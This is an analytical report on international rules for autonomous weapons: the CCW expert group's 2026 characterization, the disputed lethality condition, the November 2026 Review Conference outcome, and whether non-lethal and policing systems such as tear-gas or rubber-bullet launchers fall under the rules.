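# Which autonomous weapons rules should cover: non-lethal systems, repurposing and human control under time pressure

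## How autonomous weapons work and where their rules are being written

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Navies have used simple ones for decades, such as ship-mounted guns that fire on anything approaching fast enough to be a missile. Newer ones include small drones that circle an area and dive on whatever their software matches to a stored description of a target, such as a tank. States have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules for these weapons. They disagree about whether new rules are necessary, and those that want new rules disagree about how far the rules should go.

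A border force might install a tower with a thermal camera, a radar and software that distinguishes people from deer and alerts a guard. The tower cannot hurt anybody, and few people would call it a weapon. If the force adds a tear-gas launcher two years later and connects it to the same software, the tower can find a person, select them and fire, using mostly its original parts. A rule limited to weapons that kill might still not cover it. A rule covering all weapons might apply too late, because the border force would have bought the tower and come to rely on it before anyone had a reason to review it as a weapon. But a rule broad enough to cover the unarmed tower would also cover a lot of ordinary surveillance equipment that nobody will ever arm.

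### From sensing to strike

An attack has roughly seven steps: detect, identify, track, select, decide, engage and assess. Military manuals divide it up differently, but the work is much the same. For example, a drone with a warhead might patrol a road in search of enemy armour. It detects a possible target when its thermal camera picks up a patch warmer than the background. The designers choose how warm the patch must be, and with a low threshold the drone detects more tanks but also more tractors.

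To identify the patch, software compares its shape and heat with a target profile, a stored description of what the drone should look for, and produces a score. The score measures only how closely the object resembles the tanks in the profile, not whether the crew is trying to surrender or who is standing behind the vehicle. The software then tracks the object from one camera frame to the next so that the drone hits the object it scored. When two vehicles pass each other, or one drives under trees, the software can lose its target or switch to another.

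Selecting means choosing one of the tracked objects, perhaps the nearest or the most valuable. Deciding means judging that force against this object is right at this moment and in these surroundings. A human pilot makes that judgement as a separate act, but a drone that works by itself may only check that the score is above the threshold and the object is inside the permitted area before it strikes. Engagement is the dive or the shot, which some weapons can break off until the last seconds. Assessment means checking what the weapon hit and whether to strike again. An error in assessment can send a second drone at a wreck or at people who have come to help.

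A human can carry out any of these steps, watch over them or be missing from them. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Who decides to fire | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | A human, watching through the sensors | A human | No shot |
| Human-approved | Software proposes, a human accepts or refuses | A human | No shot |
| Human-supervised | Software | Software, while a human can stop it | The weapon fires |
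| Unsupervised | Software | Software | The weapon fires |

The last column shows most quickly how approval differs from supervision. If the person responsible looks away, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while a supervised weapon goes ahead. Only the bottom two rows fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system, although an operator who approves every proposal within two seconds does not obviously contribute more than a supervisor.

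The rows in the table describe ways of using a machine, and one machine can often move between them. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles, can be set to fire by itself or wait for an operator. Jamming is a strong reason to move down the table, because a drone that needs its operator's approval by radio is useless once the enemy cuts the link. Its makers therefore have an incentive to let it finish the attack alone. An inspector may not be able to tell from the hardware which row a machine belongs in.

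People are still involved in the bottom row, since somebody wrote the target profile, chose the area and launched the drone. Under the Geneva negotiators' draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a system still counts as an autonomous weapon when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, so long as it identifies, selects and engages them without intervention.

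### The law that already applies

A weapon without a specific treaty is still subject to general law. In armed conflict, that law is international humanitarian law (IHL), and three of its rules on attacks come up often in debates about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A tank beside a bread queue may match a target profile as well as the same tank on an empty road, but attacking it there could be disproportionate. Precautions in attack are practical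 duties that support both rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where they can, give warning if circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

People owe these duties, and with an autonomous weapon they have to fulfil most of them before they know exactly what the weapon will hit or when. A commander can partly make up for this by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates. The software has less to get wrong in an hour over a stretch of desert where only armoured columns move than in a day over a town, where the facts on which the commander judged proportionality in the morning may have changed by noon.

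Police must meet a stricter standard, which comes from human rights law, chiefly the right to life. In war, a soldier may attack someone for being an enemy fighter, even if that person poses no threat at that moment. A police officer may use force only in response to what a particular person is doing, only when lesser means will not work, and only in proportion to the danger. UN principles adopted in 1990 allow the intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The requirements of necessity and proportion also apply to tear gas and rubber bullets. This standard governs the tower on an ordinary border in peacetime, and a sensor reading that somebody has crossed a line falls far short of it.

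The Geneva talks are held under a treaty that applies to armed conflict, so a border force that armed its towers in peacetime would almost certainly fall outside any rules made there, however broadly states defined the weapon.

### The Geneva talks up to September 2026

That treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. States have so far attached five protocols to it, each covering particular weapons and binding only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban that came before the weapon was in use. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

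CCW parties first took up lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the name the talks use) in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Informal meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has handled the subject ever since. In 2023 they gave the group a more specific task, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted by the UN's disarmament office in UNODA, 2025). The group was therefore to develop parts of a possible text without first settling whether it would be binding, so governments could work on it whether or not they wanted a treaty.

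Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had spent thirty days of formal meetings on the elements over three years (transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitor on the campaigners' side.

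The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report characterises the weapons and sets out measures for keeping their use within IHL, which 日本時事新聞 summarised. States should operate LAWS under responsible human command and control. They should suitably limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and models and against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. People remain responsible for the use of a weapon and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The group excluded from the category any attack in which the people planning or carrying it out determine the specific target and the timing, such as firing an ordinary guided missile at a chosen building.

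Delegations at the preparatory meeting were already divided along the same lines as in the November dispute. Austria's delegate called the level of ambition "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Austria said the next mandate had to be a mandate to negotiate. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but said that Moscow saw no convincing case for any additional restriction or prohibition, that LAWS could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them.

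In a working paper reported by 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, found that the GGE had confirmed general principles of the law without agreeing on the content of any prohibition or restriction. The ICRC wanted negotiators to add bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support in the group but was dropped from the final text.

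### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years to take stock. One was due to open on 16 November, and three proposals for the next mandate were circulating before then.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, after twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) set out both timetables. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the following Review Conference in 2031. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued in its working paper that states can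 revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that well-used autonomy can lower the risk to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Supporters of a treaty replied that governments did not design the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria had also warned in September that without common rules each state would develop its own reading of the law. The American point about speed has some merit, but a state can drop a voluntary guideline as quickly as it adopted it, and other states cannot then accuse it of a breach.

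More states favoured a treaty than opposed one. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. At the conference itself, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so its count was not limited to states firmly committed to a treaty.

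Under the consensus rule, none of this was decisive. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one, so the talks went ahead informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the countries' positions, drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules along with the United States. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred the vaguer "international instrument" to a binding protocol. By the final hours, several of the pro-treaty states had softened their positions too, because they feared leaving with no result.

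*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. By Thursday evening Schialer's text was full of square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal on screen in the closed meeting was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This was already no longer a treaty mandate, since an "instrument" can be binding or voluntary. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. Løvold has a stake in the outcome, as an employee of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final document does not name the states that objected. However, Politico separately reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, which is consistent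 with Løvold's account.

On 21 November, the parties agreed that the GGE will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal nature is open. The GGE will examine how existing IHL applies to LAWS, what measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. It will then recommend the instrument's form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, and report in 2028. The conference also endorsed the September elements, so the group starts from an agreed characterisation of LAWS.

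Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted Stop Killer Robots calling it a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss view has some merit, because the new mandate makes a finished text more likely. Under the 2023 mandate the group could only assemble elements, and now it has to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. But the new mandate doesn't make a binding text much more likely, because the group must agree its report by consensus. Any state that refused the word "negotiate" in November can refuse a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

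In its response, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the matter at the UN Security Council on 24 November. The ICRC (2026) published her address under a title stating that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". The GGE next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September.

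Løvold concluded that states serious about rules will have to look outside the CCW. Governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which they negotiated in separate processes where no single state held a veto. But the resulting treaty binds only the states that join it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably bind Austria and Brazil and leave Russia, the United States and perhaps China unbound.

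## Whether a weapon must be lethal to be covered

Any instrument that states write on autonomous weapons, inside or outside the CCW, will probably start from paragraph 25 of the report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Russia, the United States, China, Austria and Brazil all accepted its description of these weapons, which covers a system only if it can kill. The draft that the group took into its final week had no such condition, but some delegations would not agree without it.

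### Paragraph 25, clause by clause

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the opening clause, which begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". At least one part has to be a weapon, but the parts can be in different places, so a launcher on one hill and the computer that aims it on another could form a single system. "Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which several delegations had found obscure.

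The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and the target can be a person or an object. Norway called requiring all three functions a big concession, because identification had once been an alternative to the other two. South Africa wanted to write "positively identify" to build in some certainty about targets. Norway replied that a weapon too crude to identify anything positively would then escape the rules, even though such a weapon is more worrying than an accurate one.

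Under the next condition, lethality, the system must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The clause doesn't specify whose life, so a missile that destroys a radar and kills the technician beside it seems to meet the condition. Finally, the system must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Under subparagraph (a), as in earlier drafts, a system stays in the category even if somebody has set its potential targets or their characteristics in advance. The exclusion for attacks in which people determine the target and the timing extends to a "specific group of targets", so its scope depends heavily on what counts as a group. If "all tanks in this valley" were a specific group, a commander could exempt a drone that hunts tanks for two days just by naming that class of target. Pakistan and the ICRC both raised this problem.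 According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the group's chair stated for the record before the adoption that the phrase means a grouping that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, so a class of objects from which the system chooses does not qualify.

The reference to timing grew out of a Brazilian proposal. Brazil was thinking of a munition sent after a specific target that searches for it for hours or days while the situation on the ground changes. Turkey objected that a second test would cover existing fire-and-forget weapons whose operators had already chosen the target.

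Subparagraph (b) concerns uses in which nobody dies, and (c) leaves states free to revise the whole description later.

In the 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the opening clause mentioned lethality only in the name "lethal autonomous weapon system". Subparagraph (b) provided that a system stays in the category even if it "can be used in a way that does not result in loss of life", for example to destroy objects or cause injury. A reader could take "lethal" as a label and conclude that a weapon that never kills was covered too. That reading is much harder now that the opening clause has its own condition about loss of life. A system must now be able to kill, and (b) keeps it in the category even when it is used only to destroy objects or injure people.

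The chair's recorded understanding supports the same conclusion. Under it, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and the opening clause and (b) are read together. Any system with the capability is covered whenever anyone uses it.

An exchange earlier in the week suggests the opposite. Senegal asked whether the group should exclude autonomous systems merely because they lack lethal force. The chair answered that (b) includes them, since they damage objects or cause injury. A state that wants non-lethal systems included in the category can quote this answer, but the chair was speaking about a draft, and his formal statement four days later is the better guide.

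### How the condition got into the text

On 5 June 2026 the opening clause of the chair's draft still had no lethality condition (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Machine-made transcripts of the final session's first day, 31 August, show five states asking for such a condition that morning (United Nations, 2026, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*). The United States and Israel wanted the clause to say that the system engages its target "with lethal force". India insisted on the same words and was prepared to delete (b) in return. Russia preferred "causing death to a person", because otherwise the category would include attacks that only damaged infrastructure, which in its view went beyond the group's mandate. China wanted to specify that the systems are designed to kill people.

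Ukraine thought the word "lethal" suited the mandate and saw no reason to reopen the definition of force. Its delegate said lawyers leave many notions in international humanitarian law undefined and apply them case by case. Japan did not press the point in its afternoon statement and asked delegations to respect the balance already in the paragraph.

South Korea then tried to turn these demands into a small amendment, which would add either "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the opening clause and leave (b) unchanged. It understood the existing compromise to give "lethal" its plain meaning, with (b) as an exception, so it thought that stating the plain meaning in the opening clause would change nothing of substance. Australia agreed. It thought the text had to be based on lethality but still cover lethal weapons used in a non-lethal way.

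Panama asked what "lethal force" meant, since IHL has no such concept. It gave the example of a civilian who loses a limb to an autonomous weapon but survives, and asked whether that weapon would fall outside the text. Ireland could have accepted "force" but said that "lethal" did not fit with (b) and would reopen arguments about definitions that had already taken years. New Zealand also found the amendment hard to reconcile with (b). If the group adopted it, New Zealand wanted an express understanding that "lethal" refers to what the weapon can do, and that a particular use may only injure people or damage objects. The chair's statement of 4 September comes close to that understanding. Mexico feared that a reference to lethality or to design would exclude a whole range of systems.

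The chair put "with lethal force" on the screen anyway, telling Panama that he needed the words to get consensus. When pressed to define the term, he used a definition from criminal law: force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. The United Nations transcript of the afternoon also records two proposed compromises. Switzerland proposed "force" alone. Brazil proposed "physical force", which would exclude systems without kinetic or physical effects and avoid any argument about whether the force must cause death. The United States was open to replacing "lethal force" with "force". The chair had doubts about "physical".

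Russia was willing to work with "lethal force" but shared Panama's question about its meaning, and suggested "lethal consequences" instead. Pakistan said it would find wording about consequences difficult to support, because nobody could tell whether a system was covered until it had fired. The paragraph was still open on Thursday, when the chair asked delegations to leave it alone while he thought about it, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September.

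The phrase the group adopted on Friday, "in a way that results in loss of life", is closer to Russia's suggestion than to South Korea's. It avoids an undefined term, since people can usually establish whether somebody died. But it has two drawbacks for the states that resisted. On its own, it would mean that whether a weapon belongs to the category depends on the outcome of an attack, and only the words "capable of" prevent that. It is also narrower in one respect than the phrase Panama objected to, at least as the chair understood that phrase. A weapon that reliably causes terrible injuries without killing would have used "lethal force" in his criminal-law sense, but it would not have caused loss of life.

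### The argument over the condition

Opponents of a lethality condition point out that IHL prohibits attacking a civilian whether the victim dies or loses a leg, and that it protects houses and hospitals as well as people. Panama argued that limiting the paragraph to killing would amount to reinterpreting that law. Cuba added that a weapon that does not kill can still cause suffering that the law prohibits.

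France could accept the amendment but answered that weapons outside the characterization remain subject to IHL, so there would be no legal void. India offered to repeat a sentence from the group's 2018 report saying that the word "lethality" does not prejudice the rules on the conduct of hostilities. Russia relied on the group's mandate, in which states had asked it to discuss lethal systems.

France is right about the general law, so Panama's worry about reinterpretation looks overstated. But the report also sets out measures specific to these weapons, such as limits on how long and over what area they may operate. An autonomous weapon that can maim people but not kill them would escape those measures. The mandate argument seems weaker where it goes beyond procedure. States chose the word "lethal" for the group's title and could choose another. The title is a reason for the group to be careful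 about its remit, but it is little help in deciding which weapons need rules.

Opponents also point out that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and partly on luck. Norway considered a definition impractical if a weapon could be classified only after it had been fired. South Korea and Australia, which supported the condition, had a good answer. They said they meant what a weapon is able to do, which an engineer can assess in advance.

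But the answer creates a problem for their own side, because nearly anything that strikes with force can kill someone. China gave the example of a system used to mark or light up targets on a battlefield. In extreme circumstances it could hit and kill a person, so a capability test would bring it into the category. China therefore asked for the words "designed primarily to cause death to persons".

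The main point of dispute is probably whether "lethal" refers to what a weapon can do or what it was designed to do. A condition based on capability excludes few weapons and provides little of the focus its supporters wanted, while one based on design excludes a great many. Norway observed that most weapons are built to produce a blast or an impact, which soldiers then use for various purposes, rather than specifically to kill people. In its view, a test of design intent would have reduced the category to anti-personnel systems.

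The remaining objection is that a lethality condition invites evasion. Switzerland warned that design language would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose, and Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". A maker could evade the condition by marketing a drone as an anti-vehicle weapon. Israel replied that definitions of weapons rest on design because design best reflects the intended use, and that CCW states had agreed to such language before. India distinguished "designed to" from "primarily designed to", and blamed the second phrase, which appears in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, for past disputes.

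The group rejected both phrases, and coverage depends on what a weapon can do. A maker therefore can't avoid the rules by how it markets a weapon. The test does less to stop a maker from fitting a payload too weak to kill, selling the system as outside the rules and leaving the buyer to replace the payload.

Some states that wanted a narrower text had concerns that had little to do with lethality. India worried about the effect on civilian research, since the components of these systems have more peaceful uses than military ones. Czechia did not want the category to include missile defences or the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles approaching a vehicle. Norway and Pakistan replied that a characterization imposes no obligations by itself, and Norway thought it would be easier to narrow a broad characterization later than to broaden a narrow one.

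Czechia and India have a stronger case than this reply suggests. The report's measures apply to every weapon in the category, and a government buying missile defences cannot count on negotiators to exempt those systems in two years' time. But limiting the category to lethal weapons would not help Czechia much, because a gun that shoots down missiles can also kill people.

### Four weapons as a test

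Switzerland asked supporters of the lethality condition what they wanted to exclude, and Brazil said they would have to be much clearer about it. China named a weapon, but few other supporters did. The table applies four of the proposed tests to four weapons, assuming that each weapon finds and engages its targets by itself. The answers are judgements, since nobody has ruled on any of these cases.

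| Weapon | Designed primarily to kill (China's proposal) | Capable of engaging with loss of life (adopted text) | Uses physical force (Brazil's proposal) | No condition in the opening clause (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser that only blinds people | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Jammer that cuts a drone's radio link | No | Rarely | No | Only if jamming counts as engaging |
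| Interceptor that fires a net at drones | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-tank munition | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The blinding laser is the hardest case for supporters of the lethality condition. A machine that searches a crowd for faces and blinds everyone it finds would probably fall outside the adopted category. Counting it as lethal because a blinded driver may crash would be odd, since its coverage would then depend on whether its victims happen to be driving.

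Jammers are the best argument for some limit on what the rules cover. A jammer breaks a radio link, and few people have an autonomous jammer in mind when they talk about machines deciding to use force. Brazil's wording excludes jammers for that reason. The adopted text also excludes them in most cases. However, a jammer that corrupts satellite navigation near an airport could bring down an aircraft, so it might be covered on a literal reading of "capable of".

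An interceptor that stops drones with a net can still cause a death, because a drone weighing several kilograms can kill a person if it falls on them from a hundred metres. The clause leaves open whether the interceptor has then engaged its target in a way that results in loss of life, since the person killed was never the target. Supporters of a lethality condition could reasonably use the net to argue that rules without one would be too broad. Treaty limits on nets would do little for an army that protects its barracks with them, or for civilians nearby, as long as the army fires them over empty ground.

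The anti-tank munition shows the problem with a test based on what a weapon is primarily designed to do. It can kill a tank's whole crew, yet its maker can truthfully say that it is designed to destroy vehicles. China's wording might therefore exclude one of the most familiar kinds of autonomous weapon. Brazil's "physical force" seems to give the most sensible results on these four examples, although it also covers the net, which few people worry about.

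### The blinding-laser precedent

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers a weapon that is not meant to kill. It entered into force in 1998 and prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

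Armies also use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors, and these can blind a soldier who looks into them. The protocol does not prohibit blinding as an incidental effect of legitimate use, but it requires parties to take all feasible precautions to avoid it. The ban concerns only permanent blindness, which the protocol defines as irreversible, seriously disabling and without prospect of recovery, so it does not cover a device that dazzles people for a few minutes.

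This precedent makes it hard to argue that the convention is an unsuitable place for rules on non-lethal weapons, since more than a hundred of its parties have joined a protocol on one. The convention's full title refers to excessively injurious weapons and indiscriminate effects, and does not mention death. Russia can still answer, correctly, that the GGE's own mandate is narrower than the convention, but the parties to the convention wrote that mandate.

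The precedent supports Israel and India on design, because the 1995 negotiators used a design test. They avoided the weakness of "primarily" by including weapons for which blinding is one function among several. The test suits lasers quite well, because experts can learn something about a laser's purpose from its power, its wavelength and the way it aims. An autonomous weapon is harder to judge this way, because its ability to kill may lie in a warhead that a mechanic can change in minutes without changing the software that selects targets.

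The ban on blinding lasers applies whether a soldier or a computer aims the laser, so it already covers most versions of the machine in the crowd. It would not cover an autonomous weapon that burned people's skin or damaged their hearing without killing them. States could write a separate protocol for each such injury, as they did for blindness, but they would have to anticipate each one.

### Non-lethal force in the US directive

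The United States pressed for a lethality requirement in Geneva, but its own definition of autonomous weapons does not include one. That definition is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. Sari still cited the 2023 version in August 2026. Under that version, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once activated, so non-lethal systems can qualify.

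All weapons under the directive must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Autonomous weapons generally also need the approval of senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Lethality matters only for this extra review. The department exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, and a weapon must meet all three conditions. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

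The jammer would therefore skip the senior review, as long as its users aim it at equipment. The net-firing interceptor would not qualify for this exemption because a net is kinetic. It might qualify for another, which covers human-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. An anti-tank munition that chose its own targets would go through the full review.

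This arrangement answers much of the complaint about overbreadth while still treating non-lethal systems as autonomous weapons. The jammer remains subject to the general policy and is exempt only from the most demanding procedure. The GGE could copy this by dropping the lethality condition from paragraph 25 and applying lighter measures to systems that only disrupt equipment. The American example is a limited model, though, because it is easier for a state to accept a broad definition when it also controls the exceptions. The directive is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without outside approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

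The exemption from senior review depends on the target as well as the force. It does not cover autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal force to people, however mild the intended effect.

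## Non-lethal force against people in war and policing

An autonomous weapon that shoots rubber bullets at people falls within the Geneva characterization if it can kill them, and doctors have recorded dozens of deaths from rubber bullets and similar rounds. It is less clear whether the characterization covers one that sprays tear gas. Even a Geneva text that clearly covered both would apply only in armed conflict, and most of the people who use these weapons are police officers, border guards and prison staff.

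### Five kinds of weapon and what they do

A weapon counts as non-lethal if its makers and users intend it to stop or repel people without killing them, though a particular shot may still kill.

| Kind | Intended effect | How it can maim or kill |
|---|---|---|
| Tear gas and pepper spray | Burning eyes and airways, which clear up soon after a person gets away | Suffocation or a stampede in an enclosed space, burns, a blow from the canister |
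| Electric-shock weapons | Muscle contractions that stop a person moving for a few seconds | Falls, drowning, possibly heart failure |
| Impact projectiles, such as rubber, plastic and sponge-tipped bullets | Pain from a blunt blow | Lost eyes, fractured skulls, wounds that break the skin |
| Sound devices | Noise loud enough to drive people away | Lasting hearing damage |
| Heat devices | A beam of very short radio waves that heats the skin until people move | Burns, if a person cannot get out of the beam |

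How dangerous a non-lethal weapon is depends partly on where the target is. In a 2014 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that police should not fire tear-gas grenades in closed spaces or use Tasers on people standing on walls. Testing a Taser in a laboratory won't reveal the risk of a fall from a wall. An officer can see the wall and hold fire, but an autonomous weapon would do so only if its software could recognise the danger.

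*Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), a report on crowd-control weapons, found that no organisation or study had clearly and objectively defined what makes a weapon lethal, less-lethal or non-lethal. The agencies that buy these weapons typically decide for themselves what risk of death is acceptable. A treaty that exempted non-lethal weapons might therefore let a police force decide which of its own weapons are exempt.

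### Injuries and deaths

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, a 2017 review in BMJ Open by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, covers 26 articles that met its criteria, drawn from a search of the literature from 1990 to mid-2017. Of the 1,984 injured people in those articles, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Hits to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and 83% of the permanent disabilities. Among survivors, 71% of the injuries were severe. The researchers concluded that the projectiles are too inaccurate and too easy to misuse for crowd control.

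About one in 37 of these people died, but the risk of dying after a hit is probably much lower, because doctors tend to write up serious cases and people with bruises often go home without seeing a doctor. The count of 53 deaths is almost certainly too low, since some deaths never reach a journal. The average also combines very different weapons. BMJ's *Rubber/plastic bullets used for crowd control can maim and kill* (2017), a summary of the review, mentions more than 75 types of bullet, which vary in shape, material and speed.

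Later studies are narrower but have similar findings. Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman (2021), in *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles*, described 14 patients whom one hospital treated over 48 hours of protest in 2020. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a 2024 review, reported a long and continuing series of eye injuries from rounds that release several rubber pieces at once. It warned that underreporting of such injuries by doctors may lead police to use the weapons for longer and more freely.

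The evidence on tear gas is less clear. *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects* (Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou, 2015) reviewed 35 studies of CS, one of the most common tear gases. It found life-threatening and long-term effects, which it linked to exposure in enclosed spaces. But 25 of the studies were case reports, covering 90 cases in total. Case reports can show that CS sometimes does serious harm, but not how often. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) noted that people generally consider chemical irritants safe, despite numerous reports of serious injury.

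Under the capability test the GGE adopted, these findings probably put an autonomous rubber-bullet launcher inside the category. A tear-gas launcher could be inside or outside it, depending on whether anyone expects soldiers to use it indoors.

### Why police may use tear gas and armies may not

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits its parties from using riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but allows them for law enforcement, including riot control at home. Many people find this rule backwards. Riot-control agents here are chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

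The main reason for the difference is escalation. Soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards their trench can't wait for a laboratory test to find out whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and if they assume the worst, their side may respond with something deadlier. A complete ban on gas in battle is also easier to enforce than one that exempts mild gases. Armies have also used tear gas to make killing easier. American forces in Vietnam used it to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers, which left them exposed to gunfire.

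This reasoning applies only weakly to riots. Demonstrators have no chemical weapons to retaliate with, and a government that gave up tear gas might leave its police with only batons and guns. Even where the treaty permits tear gas, police who use it must also comply with human rights law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans its parties from using a drone to find and gas enemy soldiers, whether or not a human controls it, so the lethality condition in Geneva makes little difference in that case. But the convention does not forbid police from using the same drone against demonstrators.

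### The gap between the two bodies of law

The CCW covers only armed conflict, so it leaves out riots, prisons and peacetime borders. Heyns wrote about "lethal autonomous robots" in 2013, but a year later he decided that the word "lethal" unduly restricted the discussion because it left out uses such as policing. In his United Nations report, he asked disarmament bodies and human rights bodies to engage with each other's work on the subject. He also recommended that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights convene experts on less-lethal and unmanned weapons in policing and private security.

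Police have no specific rule on non-lethal weapons that fire by themselves, but existing law still applies. In a December 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states affirmed that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, came close to providing one in 2020. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes its view that police at an assembly must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. Because this view is limited to lethal force, it brings back the Geneva problem, and a machine that gassed a demonstration might not be covered. Heyns and Maina Kiai, another UN rapporteur, had gone further in 2016, writing that officers at an assembly must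 "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Their wording covers tear gas and rubber bullets as well as live rounds, but it is a recommendation from two experts and does not bind governments.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that if companies develop autonomous weapons against people, police and other security forces may end up using them, which would probably be incompatible with human rights law. This is one of the ICRC's reasons for wanting a ban on such weapons. A CCW protocol could not regulate police conduct at a demonstration, but if it stopped states from developing these weapons for their armies, there would be fewer of them for police to buy.

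### A machine that fires by itself

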